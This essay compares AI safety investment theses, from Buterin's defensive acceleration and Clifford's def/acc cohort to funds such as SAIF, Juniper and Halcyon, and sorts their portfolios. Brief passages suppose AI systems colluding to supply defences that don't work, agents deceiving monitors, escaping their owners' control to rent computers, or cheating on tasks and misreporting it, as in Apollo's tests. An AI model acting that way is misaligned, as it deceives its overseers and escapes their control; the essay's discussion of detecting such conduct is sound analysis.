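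Buterin (2025) restated the case for defence that summer in *My response to AI 2027*. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its possible endings, an AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 with hidden biological weapons. Buterin objects that the attacker gains astonishing powers while everyone else's defences do not improve. He estimates that better air could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, instant tests threefold, and a stronger immune response 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction, and he gives a range of 10 to 20.

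He says this would stop even measles. In a population without immunity, one person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. A tenfold cut would leave that number between 1.2 and 1.8, so the disease would keep spreading until an 18-fold cut brought it down to one or fewer. His claim therefore holds only near the top of his range, and only if almost everyone adopts the measures. He is more persuasive when he argues that the defences don't have to stop an attack completely, because an AI that expects its attack to partly fail may never launch it. But AI systems would probably design many of these defences, and if the most capable systems were working together, they could supply defences that don't work.

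The same essay is more supportive of restraint than his first. Buterin now writes plainly that slowing superintelligence down is good, and that openness doesn't justify speeding up the most capable models. He still emphasizes freedom. ForkLog's *Buterin Envisions Future Alliance Between AI and Ethereum* (2026) reports that he wants AI development to put human freedom and security first. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), which a16z published in May, he discusses "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe and help them coordinate without taking away their freedom.

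A venture fund can act on only part of this, because it can invest in a company that makes rapid tests but not in a pause on AI development.

### Matt Clifford's version

Matt Clifford took up the part of defensive acceleration that investors can fund. He co-founded Entrepreneurs First (EF), a London investor that helps talented people find co-founders and start companies. In 2023 he advised the British government on its AI Safety Institute and helped lead negotiations for the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024) describes two ways to deal with a dangerous technology. Society can "blunt the spear" by banning or regulating it, or "strengthen the shield" by building better defences. Clifford chose the second and announced that he would run a group of founders to work on it.

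He quotes Buterin with approval but drops much of Buterin's philosophy. Def/acc doesn't require a product to spread power. For example, Clifford would be happy for a company to sell health ministries a secret method of detecting new viruses in sewage, whereas Buterin would want the method published and the equipment cheap enough for a town to run itself.

The state is a natural customer for def/acc. Clifford asks what tools governments will need against terrorists with much stronger hacking abilities, and he wishes for better missile defence. Buterin worries that military technology is safe only as long as its owners behave well. He also asks more of governments than Clifford does, since he wants liability rules and possibly an emergency brake on computing. Clifford's pitch doesn't depend on the reader's view of regulation, which is useful for recruiting founders.

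Clifford expects defensive work to "produce some great companies". Buterin tells developers to build profitable things, but thinks avoiding central control rules out many of the usual ways of making money. For example, a company that publishes its vaccine recipe can't charge a monopoly price for the vaccine.

Clifford overstates the case when he calls defensive technology "close to a free lunch". A country that could stop its rival's missiles could attack without fear of retaliation, so missile defence gives the rival a reason to build more missiles. Defences against pandemics have little or none of this problem because they do less to help their owner attack others.

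### From the thesis to a cohort

EF usually invests in people before they have a company, so a thesis has more influence there than at an ordinary fund, which chooses among ideas founders already have. Clifford could shape the ideas themselves through the people he admitted, the advisers they met and the questions he set them. For example, he asked what it would take for a world with billions of AI agents to go well.

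He announced the programme on 20 May 2024, closed applications on 17 July and set 2 September as the last date to join. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, agreed to speak at the launch. Other advisers included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Kate Bingham, who had led Britain's Vaccine Taskforce. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address major world problems, directed listeners to the programme at the start of a podcast interview with Buterin. Its audience already included many people worried about AI, so the programme probably drew people who already shared Clifford's concerns. Some of them might have started a safety company or taken a research job without it.

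Participants received living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for a co-founder and an idea. In return, EF got the option to invest $125,000 for 8% of the resulting company, plus another $125,000 on a "most favoured nation" SAFE. This kind of SAFE has no cap of its own, but its holder can take any better terms the company later offers another investor. If a team then raised money at the $10 million cap that the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund uses, EF's second $125,000 would convert into a further 1.25%.

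The 8% stake values a new company at about $1.6 million ($125,000 ÷ 0.08). That is a high price for founders to pay, though at that stage they may have little more than a plan and a team. The stake is ordinary equity on the same terms as all EF programmes, and the terms Clifford published do not tie a company to defence. A team that joined to build pandemic sensors could switch to advertising software, and EF would still own its shares.

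Microsoft became the cohort's exclusive cloud partner and offered its startups up to $350,000 in credits to train models or run existing ones such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. These credits encourage defensive startups to depend on the kind of large central supplier that Buterin wants the world to rely on less.

EF's def/acc thesis is fragile because it depends so heavily on one partner. Clifford had promised to run the programme himself and advise every team that EF funded. He has since become head of international affairs at Anthropic and EF's non-executive chair, and he describes def/acc on his website as something he ran in 2024. EF has done well since then, raising money in 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 billion. According to its application page, EF looks for people who keep outperforming their peers and have "the ambition to build a company in the U.S.", which are sensible filters for commercial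 success but have nothing to do with defence.

Clifford lists nine companies that EF has funded, without tying any of them to def/acc. One is Aztec, which makes privacy software for Ethereum. It would fit easily among Buterin's cyber defences, but it started years before def/acc existed, so EF evidently didn't need the thesis to back it.

### Grants for defences that are hard to sell

Buterin's circle has relied more on gifts. Balvi, which began with a windfall of Shiba Inu cryptocurrency in 2021, funds work on Covid and other airborne diseases, including ultraviolet lamps, air monitors and vaccines. Buterin reports that it requires projects to be open source, so anyone may use and copy the designs. This condition would put off most venture investors. Buterin says some recipients have still built successful businesses, but that the leading vaccine and medical-device projects in the field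 remain proprietary.

Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source work, has used a method called quadratic funding to decide how much money projects get. Buterin helped develop the method. Members of the public make small donations, and a central pot tops them up. The formula adds the square roots of the donations to a project and squares the total, so a project with many small donors gets far more matching money than one that raises the same amount from a single donor. A hundred people who give $1 each produce a score of (100 × √1)² = 10,000, while one person who gives $100 produces (√100)² = 100.

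The formula doesn't distinguish defence from attack. Buterin points out that a fully neutral version would fund both sides of a war. After Twitter influencers won some of the largest sums in one round, he proposed letting people also pay to reduce a project's funding, an idea many of them hated. In his later experiment, deep funding, jurors answer easier questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. AI models estimate the answers for all the other pairs, and the method favours the models that agree best with the jury. That may reduce the advantage of popular projects, but the jurors still need to know which uses of a technology count as harm.

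### Who gains first from a flaw finder?

Software that finds security flaws is a hard case for defensive acceleration because a company can use it to repair its own code and a criminal can use it to break in. Buterin expects it to help attackers at first if they alone have the best version. He thinks that once everyone has it, developers will run it on every program before release, leaving attackers no flaws to find.

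The argument about order also applies to a single product. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and a tool can find 80 of them. If the developer runs the tool and fixes all 80 before release, a criminal with the same tool finds nothing. If the criminal gets the tool six months before the developer, he can exploit those 80 flaws until the developer fixes them.

But that good outcome assumes that both sides' tools find the same flaws. If the criminal's tool is just as good but finds flaws independently of the developer's, it would find about 80% of the 20 remaining flaws, or 16, and he may need only one. To protect against this, the defender needs a better tool than the attacker's, or mathematical proof that the most important parts of the program have no such flaws. Buterin hopes that AI will help produce such proofs, and admits that he is more optimistic than most cybersecurity experts.

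Before investing, an investor can partly judge whether a product will help defenders more than attackers. A tool that works only on code its customer owns, and that writes fixes for the flaws it finds, mostly helps defenders. Selling undisclosed flaws to the highest bidder mostly helps attackers, even if the company markets itself as defensive. Price also affects who is protected. If a product costs $500,000 a year, banks will be safer but small clinics won't, and criminals may target the clinics instead.

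An investor can't control whether a rival releases a similar tool to everyone or a later owner changes who can buy the product. If a general-purpose AI model becomes equally good at finding flaws, criminals won't need the startup's product. An investor can therefore reasonably guess whom a product will help in its first year or two, but has little basis for a forecast over the ten-year life of a fund.

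### What doesn't count as defensive?

The defensive label is attractive because investors don't want to fund attacks. A drone maker can call its drones a deterrent, and a surveillance company can call its cameras protection. Buterin admits to stretching the label somewhat himself. His first essay includes software that helps a community find points of agreement, which is useful but doesn't defend against an attacker. He has also met people who call themselves d/acc and describe their focus as "OFFENSE".

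Frontier laboratories can use the argument too. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that defence would need powerful, aligned AI, and added that "we must not let that become an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison 2026). He may well be right on both points. But if the most capable model in the world counts as defensive technology because defenders will use it, the term no longer excludes anything, and d/acc becomes the techno-optimism that Buterin set out to correct.

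Kevin Owocki, a co-founder of Gitcoin, has tried to make the term stricter. Owocki (2026), in *d/acc Ecosystem*, sorts the field into information, biological, coordination, infrastructure and democratic defence. He wants a public map, continually updated, that shows what exists, who has funded it and what is missing. He would judge each technology by five tests:

- how clear, severe and likely the threat is
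- whether the technology helps defence much more than attack
- whether ordinary people can afford and use it
- whether it makes whole systems less likely to fail
- whether it has already prevented harm

These are good questions, and many products would fail at least one of them. But two of them conflict for a flaw finder, because giving the tool to everyone makes it more accessible and also lets criminals use it. Owocki doesn't say how much weight each question should get, so two honest investors could use his list and reach opposite verdicts.

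The last test suits grant-makers better than venture funds. Owocki favours retroactive funding, which rewards projects after they have proved their worth, though he has an interest in that approach because of Gitcoin's work. A pre-seed investor has to decide before the product exists. Even years later, there may be little evidence of whether the product worked, because a successful defence leaves little to measure. If a city installs virus detectors and has no epidemic, the detectors may have prevented one or the city may have been lucky.

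## The case for risk-focused funds: make safety a business

Clifford's def/acc programme was one of a firm's many projects. Risk-focused funds exist partly to promote safety, though they still have to make money for their investors.

Geoff Ralston runs the simplest of them, the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund (SAIF). In *Accelerating Safely*, he calls it a bet on a future that is "both accelerated and aligned". He complains that parts of Silicon Valley treat safety as a dirty word and dismiss anyone who raises it as an enemy of progress, and he proposes to fix this by making safety profitable.

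### Ralston's comparison with aviation and cybersecurity

Ralston's *How profits can drive AI safety* argues that people adopt a dangerous technology only once they trust it. Passengers take about five billion flights a year without worrying, because decades of careful work have made flying routine. He thinks cybersecurity, now a $300 billion industry, is a closer parallel. In his view it made the internet economy possible, since people wouldn't bank or shop online without some confidence that the systems were secure. If he is right, AI companies that neglect safety will eventually run out of customers.

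The comparison with aviation also supports a role for government, which Ralston emphasizes less. Private companies built the better engines and instruments, but governments certify aircraft, investigate crashes and can ground a whole fleet. Passengers can't inspect an engine, so without those checks airlines would have been tempted to save money on maintenance. Aviation is evidence that safety companies can do well under strict rules, but we can learn little from it about how they would do without them.

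Cybersecurity is better evidence because much of the spending on it is voluntary. A bank buys protection because thieves would otherwise take its money. But if an AI lab's model helps a stranger make a pathogen, most of the victims will not be the lab's customers.

Ralston asks whether AI safety companies can become profitable and lasting businesses, and answers "They must." That is a reason to try, not evidence that customers will pay.

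### Why start a company rather than a charity?

Supporters of safety companies point first to how much money investors can provide. Flapping Airplanes, a young AI laboratory, raised $180 million in a single round, about as much as one of the largest AI safety grant-makers gives away in a year. A company can also offer shares to its first employees, which a nonprofit can't. A nonprofit that loses its main donor may have no other funder to ask, while a company with paying customers can approach dozens of other investors.

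They also argue that products spread more easily than papers. A research team that publishes a way to catch jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) must rely on busy engineers to read the paper and rebuild the method. A company can sell the same method with a contract and a support line, and large organisations are used to buying products that way.

An instruction to an AI agent passes through filters, routing software and logs as well as the AI laboratory's own safeguards, and outside companies can sell safety checks at several of these points. Card payments are similar in that the shop's terminal, the payment processor, the card network and the bank can each stop a fraudulent payment, even though only the bank releases the money. Once safety checks are for sale, governments can also require them more easily. A legislator who wants hospitals to monitor their AI agents,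 for example, can point to existing suppliers and their prices.

The most interesting argument is that a team can learn from revenue whether its work is useful. Researchers funded by grants may spend years on a method nobody needs, as long as they can persuade grant-makers. A startup making the same mistake would find out sooner because it would run out of money.

But revenue is a good guide for safety work only when customers would notice if the product failed. For example, one product for monitoring AI agents might catch 99% of ordinary rule-breaking but no deliberate deception, while another catches 90% of ordinary rule-breaking and half of all deception. Most buyers have never knowingly encountered a deceptive agent, so they would choose the first product, and its makers would take their sales as proof that they are working on the right problem.

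Safety companies might also speed up the technology they are meant to make safe. Their supporters reply that far more people and money already go into making AI more capable, so a few startups would add little to the pace. That reply is hard to reconcile with Ralston's argument. If acceleration will stall without safety products, as he believes, then selling them lets it continue. That would be worthwhile if the products also dealt with the worst dangers, but not if they mainly made businesses comfortable using AI that was still dangerous in other ways.

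The supporters have a stronger argument when they say that nobody should assume the market will fill every gap. People had paid by card online since the 1990s, but Stripe, which made these payments easy for programmers to set up, wasn't founded until 2010. If AI is changing quickly, a safety product that arrives six months earlier because one small fund took a chance on it could matter a good deal.

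### Six funds with different ideas of risk

The main risk-focused funds agree that AI could do serious harm, but they look for quite different companies.

| Fund | What it looks for | Money behind it | First investment | What it passes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAIF | Products for AI safety and security, very broadly defined | Undisclosed | $100,000, usually before a seed round | Fully autonomous weapons |
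| Juniper Ventures | AI assurance | Two funds, with $2.5 million from DNV in the second | $100,000 to $1.5 million, at pre-seed and seed | Anything it doesn't class as assurance |
| Halcyon | AI safety, biosecurity and critical cybersecurity | A nonprofit that later added a venture fund | Grants or shares, sometimes before an organisation exists | Problems outside those fields |
| Lionheart Ventures | AI and new mental health treatments | $10 million so far for its second fund | $100,000 to $5 million, mostly at pre-seed and seed | All other sectors |
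| Mythos Ventures | "AGI-proof" and prosocial companies | $14 million from more than four dozen investors | $100,000 to $2 million, at an early stage | Incremental improvements |
| Metaplanet | Technology for humanity's long-term survival | An evergreen firm, with no fixed closing date | $100,000 to $5 million, at seed and Series A | Well-known immediate risks |

Most of the cheque sizes come from the investor directories NFX (*Investing Profile* of Juniper's co-founder Nick Fitz), F4 Fund (*Lionheart Ventures*) and Angels Partners (*Metaplanet*). The Mythos range comes from Best of AI's *Mythos Ventures grabs $14M for inaugural fund to invest in AI* (2023).

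These funds are very small. a16z's $15 billion is more than 600 times what Mythos and Lionheart together raised for the funds in the table. But an 8% stake in a company that sold for $300 million would return more than the $14 million Mythos raised.

Juniper has the narrowest stated thesis. It started its first fund in 2024 and invests only in AI assurance, but it uses the term for much more than testing and insurance. It mentors fellows at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS's description for applicants, *Juniper Ventures*, lists energy, hardware and physical networking as assurance, along with audits, interpretability and insurance.

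Juniper also published the AI Assurance Technology Report in 2024 to map the field for founders and investors. People raising money for safety startups now cite a projection that the assurance market will reach $276 billion by 2030. That is almost as large as Ralston's figure for the whole cybersecurity industry, and the market has about four years to reach it. Such a forecast helps persuade limited partners, but it is weak evidence of demand, especially when the category is so loosely defined.

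Metaplanet takes nearly the opposite approach. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, founded it in 2011, and by 2023 it had backed more than 150 startups, according to Motherbase's *Metaplanet*. It tends to skip well-known immediate risks because they already get plenty of attention and investment. It would probably pass on a company that stops chatbots from leaking customer data, though such a company would suit Juniper very well. This makes sense for an investor who cares about counterfactual effect, the difference its own money makes, but neglected ideas are sometimes neglected for good reasons.

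Metaplanet's evergreen structure suits the thesis because the firm doesn't have to sell its holdings by a fixed date, so it can wait longer than a ten-year fund for a difficult technology to work. According to its website text, which NetAtlas recorded in December 2025, Metaplanet promises founders continued financing and a "no-meddling attitude". Founders may like that, but it means Metaplanet can apply its beliefs mainly when it chooses companies. If a company later drifts towards a more profitable and less useful product, an investor that has promised not to meddle can do little except refuse to fund the next stage.

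Lionheart thinks that people need to become wiser as their technology becomes more powerful. It argues on its home page, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Lionheart Ventures Official Website*, that poor mental health damages society's ability to make good decisions. So the firm invests in psychedelic medicine and devices that alter brain activity, as well as in AI. It also promises to consider counterfactual impact. The firm shows some interest in extreme dangers too, since the student internships advertised in *Lionheart Ventures*, from St Anne's College, Oxford, can include research on existential risk.

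Lionheart's thesis is flexible enough that almost any treatment that helps people think clearly could count as preparation for advanced AI. The firm's older investments include an astrology app and shared electric scooters, though F4 Fund says Lionheart narrowed its focus over time.

Lionheart's small size limits how far it can act on its beliefs. It has raised $10 million so far for its second fund, according to Venture Capital Journal's *Lionheart Ventures raises $10m for Fund II, target size unknown*, and its usual cheque is about $1.5 million, according to F4 Fund. If fees took $2 million over the life of the fund, the rest would pay for five such cheques. Lionheart would have to raise much more, or write smaller cheques, to hold a normal venture portfolio. It also usually joins rounds that other investors lead. The lead investor normally negotiates the price and main terms, so Lionheart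 has few chances to ask for conditions that protect a company's safety purpose. Juniper often leads rounds, according to the directory Superscout, so it is better placed to ask for them.

Mythos Ventures starts from a prediction about AI progress. Vishal Maini, a former DeepMind researcher, founded the firm in 2023 (Bloomberg, *Google DeepMind Alum Raises $14 Million for New AI Venture Firm*, 2023). In its launch statement, Mythos says it wants "AGI-proof" companies, ones that could still compete once artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at almost every mental task) is widely available. It also wants technologies that make civilisation more resilient, and it promises to analyse risks before investing.

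The first of these tests is whether a company survives as a business, which it can do without making anyone safer. Mythos named three of its first four companies. Elicit makes an AI research assistant, Monumental carves stone with robots, and ValueBase estimates property values to help governments tax land. Elicit could help people reason about difficult questions, including dangerous ones. The other two may do a lot of good, but they have no obvious connection to harm from AI. Metaplanet is one of Mythos's limited partners, so some of the money Tallinn intended for long-term survival has indirectly funded these companies.

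### What SAIF's three companies sell

SAIF's wish list is also broad, including better information security, interpretability tools, early warning of new pathogens, "superhuman forecasting tools" and software that helps people negotiate trade deals and treaties. Ralston told TechCrunch that he wanted companies whose main aim was safe AI "as I have (very broadly) defined it" (quoted in Briefly's *Former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston launches new AI 'safety' fund*). The only thing he clearly ruled out was fully autonomous weapons. With so few exclusions, SAIF's portfolio depends mostly on Ralston's judgement of founders, and he says he is very selective about people and ideas.

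Three of SAIF's companies show what the thesis has produced so far. Lucid Computing provides cryptographic proof of where an AI model is running. A hospital that must keep patients' records inside its own country usually has to trust its cloud supplier to do so, but Lucid's product lets it check. The hospital is paying to comply with privacy rules, though the same proof could help inspectors enforce an agreement on dangerous AI. For example, Buterin's emergency brake on computing would be much easier to police if governments could tell where the chips were.

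The AI Underwriting Company develops insurance standards for AI agents. Suppose a retailer wants $10 million of cover for an agent that issues refunds, and the insurer expects a 2% chance each year of having to pay the full amount. The insurer must charge at least $200,000 a year to cover expected claims. If the chance is only 1% for agents that pass certain tests, the minimum premium falls to $100,000, and the retailer has a reason to spend up to $100,000 a year on passing them.

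Insuring AI agents is one of the better ways to make safety profitable, because the insurer loses money if its tests are poor. However, the insurer only has a financial incentive to prevent losses up to the policy's limit. If the limit is $10 million, an agent that causes $10 billion of damage costs the insurer the same as one that causes $10 million.

Chimera Cybersecurity uses AI to defend small businesses against digital attacks as they happen. It could help protect small clinics, which lack the expensive defences that banks have. It deals with criminals who use AI, but would do little about a model that its makers had lost control of.

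### How much influence does 1% give?

SAIF's standard $100,000 buys 1% of a company at the $10 million cap. If the next round values the company at $4 million before the new money comes in, the same $100,000 converts into about 2.5%. If the valuation is $20 million, SAIF still gets 1%, now worth $200,000 on paper. The holder of a SAFE can't vote until it converts into shares, and a 1% stake would rarely decide a vote afterwards.

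The fund's total spending is also modest. Granted AI, a funding directory, says the portfolio includes more than 25 companies. At $100,000 each, 25 first cheques total $2.5 million, half the $5 million that a16z and others invested in Promptfoo's seed round.

Any influence SAIF has must therefore come mainly from the time Ralston spends with its startups. His weekly office hours are meant to help each one set priorities, find customers and raise seed money. Meeting 25 companies for an hour each would take 25 hours a week, while the average venture investor spends 18 hours a week on a whole portfolio. He is unlikely to keep that up for every company for years, so his advice probably matters most in the first few months.

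Those months can matter a lot. Two founders with a tool that shows why a model gave a particular answer might not yet know whether to sell it to laboratories that want to catch deception or to advertisers who want more persuasive chatbots. One conversation with an experienced investor could settle it. But Ralston also has to help them find a product that people will buy, which conflicts with his safety aim if the advertisers are ready to pay and the laboratories aren't.

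SAIF also coaches founders on applying to Y Combinator. McKay concludes in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups* that SAIF is a stepping stone to larger investors, so founders may soon have to weigh its advice against advice from those investors.

### Juniper's second fund and its industrial backer

Juniper's second fund has an unusual limited partner in DNV, a Norwegian company that checks and certifies ships, energy equipment and other things that can kill people when they fail. After working with Juniper for about six months, DNV committed $2.5 million as part of a wider plan to invest in AI assurance.

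Unlike a pension fund, which would mainly want a good return, DNV also stands to learn which testing methods work, and it might one day use the startups' products or buy the startups. DNV's involvement could help Juniper's companies, since a startup with a new way to test AI in power stations needs someone who knows power stations, but it could also pull them towards industrial customers. DNV says it wants AI to be safe to use in high-risk settings. This is valuable, but making a model run a turbine reliably doesn't stop it from helping somebody design a weapon.

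The fund's first three investments deal with very different risks. Apollo Research, which began as a nonprofit, looks for deceptive or manipulative behaviour in AI models and ways to reduce it. A tester might give a model a task with an easy way to cheat, then check whether the model reports what it did. Laboratories have reason to pay for such tests before releasing a model, and so do companies that give AI agents access to important systems. Of the three, Apollo works most directly on the danger that people could lose control of AI.

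Alien Labs is building a way to verify the identity of people and AI agents. If an agent asks a company's accounts department to send future payments to a new bank account, the department needs to know whose agent it is. The immediate risk is fraud, but verified identities could in principle also make it harder for an agent that had escaped its owner's control to rent computers or move money. That would work only if most services turned away agents that couldn't identify themselves, which services will be reluctant to do because they would lose customers.

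Workshop Labs develops private AI systems for people and organisations that handle sensitive information. A law firm could use AI on a client's files with less fear that somebody else would see them. But the same privacy could protect someone planning an attack, because a supplier that can't see how people use its model can't easily spot misuse. Juniper may have good answers, and a careful design might block dangerous requests without revealing ordinary ones. Still, the user is the paying customer, and making AI secure for them can require opposite choices from making it safe for everyone else.

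A fund with a different thesis could have made at least two of these investments. Fraud and confidentiality are familiar business problems, and many ordinary security investors back companies that solve them. The Apollo investment is better evidence that Juniper's beliefs matter, because a firm has to take deceptive AI seriously before it will invest in a market for detecting it.

### Dangers that are hard to sell against

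Ralston writes that some of the gravest dangers are "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions". He names existential threats from misaligned AI, permanent authoritarian rule through surveillance, and the breakdown of any shared sense of what is real. He thinks these need public money, international cooperation and long-term research on alignment and governance.

This is a large concession from someone who runs a safety fund, since these are some of the main reasons people worry about AI. SAIF could still be worthwhile, because fewer successful cyberattacks would be good in themselves and companies that sell monitoring today may develop skills that laboratories need later. But the concession means that a successful safety industry could grow while the worst risks stayed much the same.

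Mike McCormick, who founded Halcyon, reached a similar view as a partner at GPV, a San Francisco venture capital firm that manages more than $1 billion. He left in 2022. In The Delphi Podcast's *Mike McCormick*, recorded in 2025, he says that an investment committee can be hard to persuade of unusual ideas. He also calls venture investment a "really narrow tool" for a global problem, because it can't pay for policy work, nonprofit research or public communication. So he began with grants and a nonprofit, and added a venture fund later.

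His account of how to prevent an engineered pandemic shows why he wanted both. He favours defence at every stage:

- Developers of biological models leave data about viruses out of the training set.
- Laboratories train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and hire people to try to break those refusals.
- Security software spots jailbreaks as they happen and removes the user.
- Governments or charities stockpile masks and prepare vaccines and antiviral drugs.

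A startup could sell the security software to laboratories now. Leaving data out of a training set isn't a product, and a stockpile of masks earns nothing until a pandemic begins. An investor who could only buy shares could fund the security software but would have to ignore much of the rest of the list.

Halcyon covers a similarly wide range. MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)* invites projects on interpretability, AI control, screening of DNA orders and protection of critical infrastructure. McCormick looks for people who have built large companies or held senior posts in government or research, then helps them move into this work. By the time of the podcast, Halcyon had started 16 organisations and helped them raise about $250 million. McCormick's later profile on Founder Lodge puts the totals at more than 20 organisations and over $300 million.

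These totals don't show how much of the money depended on Halcyon. People who have already built large companies can usually raise money without much help. Halcyon's main contribution may have been getting them to start a safety organisation instead of another business software company, which fundraising totals don't measure.

McCormick compares the nonprofit to the support team that a large venture firm builds for its companies, because the nonprofit already knows the researchers, lawmakers and potential customers. These connections give the fund an advantage but also a conflict of interest. If the nonprofit can help either a company the fund partly owns or a research group that will publish everything, the fund makes money only from the company. Goodfire, an interpretability company, shows how closely the nonprofit and the fund can work together. McCormick's account of it begins with career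 grants, and the company is now one of his investments.

Metaplanet invests in startups and also funds non-commercial research on existential risk. SAIF backs only for-profit companies, so a researcher who wants to give a discovery away would need other funding.

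## What each group of investors has bought: the portfolios compared

If beliefs decide what investors back, funds with different beliefs should own different kinds of company. Juniper, SAIF and Halcyon have enough publicly named holdings to check this, and a16z and Founders Fund, on the techno-optimist side, have roughly enough. Lightspeed and Insight Partners are a useful comparison because they are also large investors but aren't known for any particular view of AI risk.

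Defensive acceleration (d/acc) has no portfolio that can be counted. Clifford doesn't say which companies came out of his 2024 programme at Entrepreneurs First (EF). Owocki (2026), in *The d/acc Ecosystem*, calls d/acc "a banner without an army" and writes that nobody has comprehensively mapped the field or checked which projects live up to their defensive claims.

### A rule for sorting the companies

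Superscout names twelve Juniper companies as of March 2026. Superscout's *SAIF (Safe AI Fund)* puts the fund's portfolio at more than 25 companies, but only eleven are named. Eight appear in a second Superscout entry, and the other three are Lucid Computing, the AI Underwriting Company and Glacis. Halcyon's ten companies come from McCormick's online profile, Granted AI, Fundable's *Halcyon Futures* and Startup Intros' *Halcyon Ventures*, which dates from April 2026. McCormick's profile mixes Halcyon's investments with some that McCormick made earlier.

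For the large funds, New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the AI safety market* lists 33 rounds worth $817 million from January 2025 to March 2026 and names the most active investors. Goodfire's announcements add one holding for Lightspeed. Adekoya (2025), a student review of four venture firms, names some of Founders Fund's companies.

The sorting rule is as follows:

- Place each company by what its main product does for the customer, in one category only.
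- Count a test as security if it looks for ways to attack an AI system, and as assurance if it measures how well the system behaves.
- Count identity checks, filters and privacy protections for AI as security.
- Leave out nonprofits, because nobody can own shares in them, and frontier laboratories, because their money pays for capability and safety together.
- Put a company under "other" if it does none of the five kinds of work or its description is too vague to tell.

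| Fund | AI security | AI assurance | Alignment tooling | Basic alignment research | Neurotechnology | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| SAIF | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Halcyon | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Share of the 25 sorted holdings | 32% | 44% | 16% | 8% | 0% | |
| a16z | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Founders Fund | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Lightspeed | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
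| Insight Partners | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Share of the 13 sorted holdings | 46% | 38% | 8% | 0% | 8% | |

The "other" column is blank for the large funds because nearly everything they own would belong there.

The risk-focused funds' companies are listed here by category so that readers can repeat the count. The security companies are Gray Swan, Workshop Labs, Alien, Astha AI, Chimera, SureMark and Asymmetric. The assurance companies are Lucid, the AI Underwriting Company, Haize Labs, Andon Labs, AgentHub and Mission Control AI. Goodfire and Apollo Research count as alignment tooling. Softmax, which studies how AI agents might learn to cooperate, is the only company in basic research. "Other" contains FutureSearch (AI forecasting), Musubi (catching scams and abuse on online platforms), Red Queen Bio (biosecurity), NewsGuard, Archia and Glacis.

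Among the large funds' investments, Promptfoo, Keycard, Straiker, Virtue AI and Truth Systems are security companies, while LMArena, Fiddler AI and Darwin AI count as assurance. Neuralink, which makes brain implants, is the only neurotechnology company.

Security and assurance together make up 76% of the risk-focused funds' sorted holdings and 85% of the large funds'. This small gap is partly due to counting a company once for every fund that owns it. If each company is counted only once, the two categories include 13 of the risk-focused funds' 16 companies (81%) and 8 of the large funds' 10 (80%). Some of the placements are debatable. For example, Gray Swan and Haize Labs do similar work, and moving Haize Labs to security would raise the risk-focused funds' security share to 40% and lower their assurance share to 36%, without changing the total for the two.

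The funds that worry most about catastrophe have mostly backed companies that make the same kinds of product as those backed by other investors. The exceptions are Apollo, which looks for deception in AI models, and Softmax. None of the four large funds appears as an investor in anything similar, unless a frontier laboratory counts.

Investors' beliefs make a much bigger difference to the share of a portfolio related to safety. By this rule, ten of Juniper's twelve companies do safety work. Adekoya reports that Sequoia has about 70 AI companies, and the review singles out only Safe Superintelligence (SSI) as a safety venture.

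### Two hard cases

NewsGuard, a SAIF company, employs journalists to rate the reliability of news sites. It also tests how often chatbots repeat false claims, which is an audit of an AI system. Ralston defines AI safety broadly enough to include it. But the ratings are the main product, and they would be just as useful if chatbots didn't exist, so NewsGuard goes under "other". Counting it as assurance would raise SAIF's assurance total from four to five but wouldn't change the overall pattern.

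Counting SSI's work as basic alignment research would change the pattern a great deal. It would put a16z and Sequoia among the largest investors in the field, since the $1 billion round they joined equals 10,000 of SAIF's usual $100,000 cheques. But SSI is also trying to build superintelligence, the source of the danger, and outsiders can't tell how it divides the money between the two.

The table excludes AI laboratories, which removes holdings from both groups of investors. Lightspeed owns part of Anthropic, and so does Lionheart, according to F4 Fund. For readers who think a careful laboratory is the best safety investment available, the table is missing its most important row.

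Lionheart isn't in the table because F4 Fund's selection of Lionheart's holdings consists mostly of companies whose names begin with A, B or C. Lionheart's portfolio includes the neurotechnology companies Cognigenics, which works on genetic treatments for mental illness, and NeuroBionics. The risk-focused group's neurotechnology figure would therefore not be zero if the table included Lionheart.

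### The same products from different companies

The portfolios of Juniper, SAIF and Halcyon overlap heavily. Together, their lists contain 22 companies, nine of which appear on at least two lists. Goodfire and Lucid appear on all three. Seven of Halcyon's ten companies are also on Juniper's list.

The overlap isn't surprising, because the funds find companies through the same small community. Seldon Labs, an accelerator for AI safety startups, included Andon Labs and Lucid in its first San Francisco batch, according to an account on Manifund, a site where people raise money for charitable projects. Seldon's founder, Esben Kran, is also a platform partner at Juniper, according to MATS. When three risk-focused funds back the same startup, they may be relying on one another's judgement, so their agreement is weaker evidence of quality than three independent decisions would be.

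The 22 companies overlap very little with the wider market. Only Haize Labs is also among the 33 companies in New Market Pitch's list. Goodfire would have been a second, but the list omits both of its large rounds from the period. The small overlap may be partly because small funds invest earlier than the rounds that make the news, but that can't be the whole explanation, since five of the 33 rounds were below $2 million.

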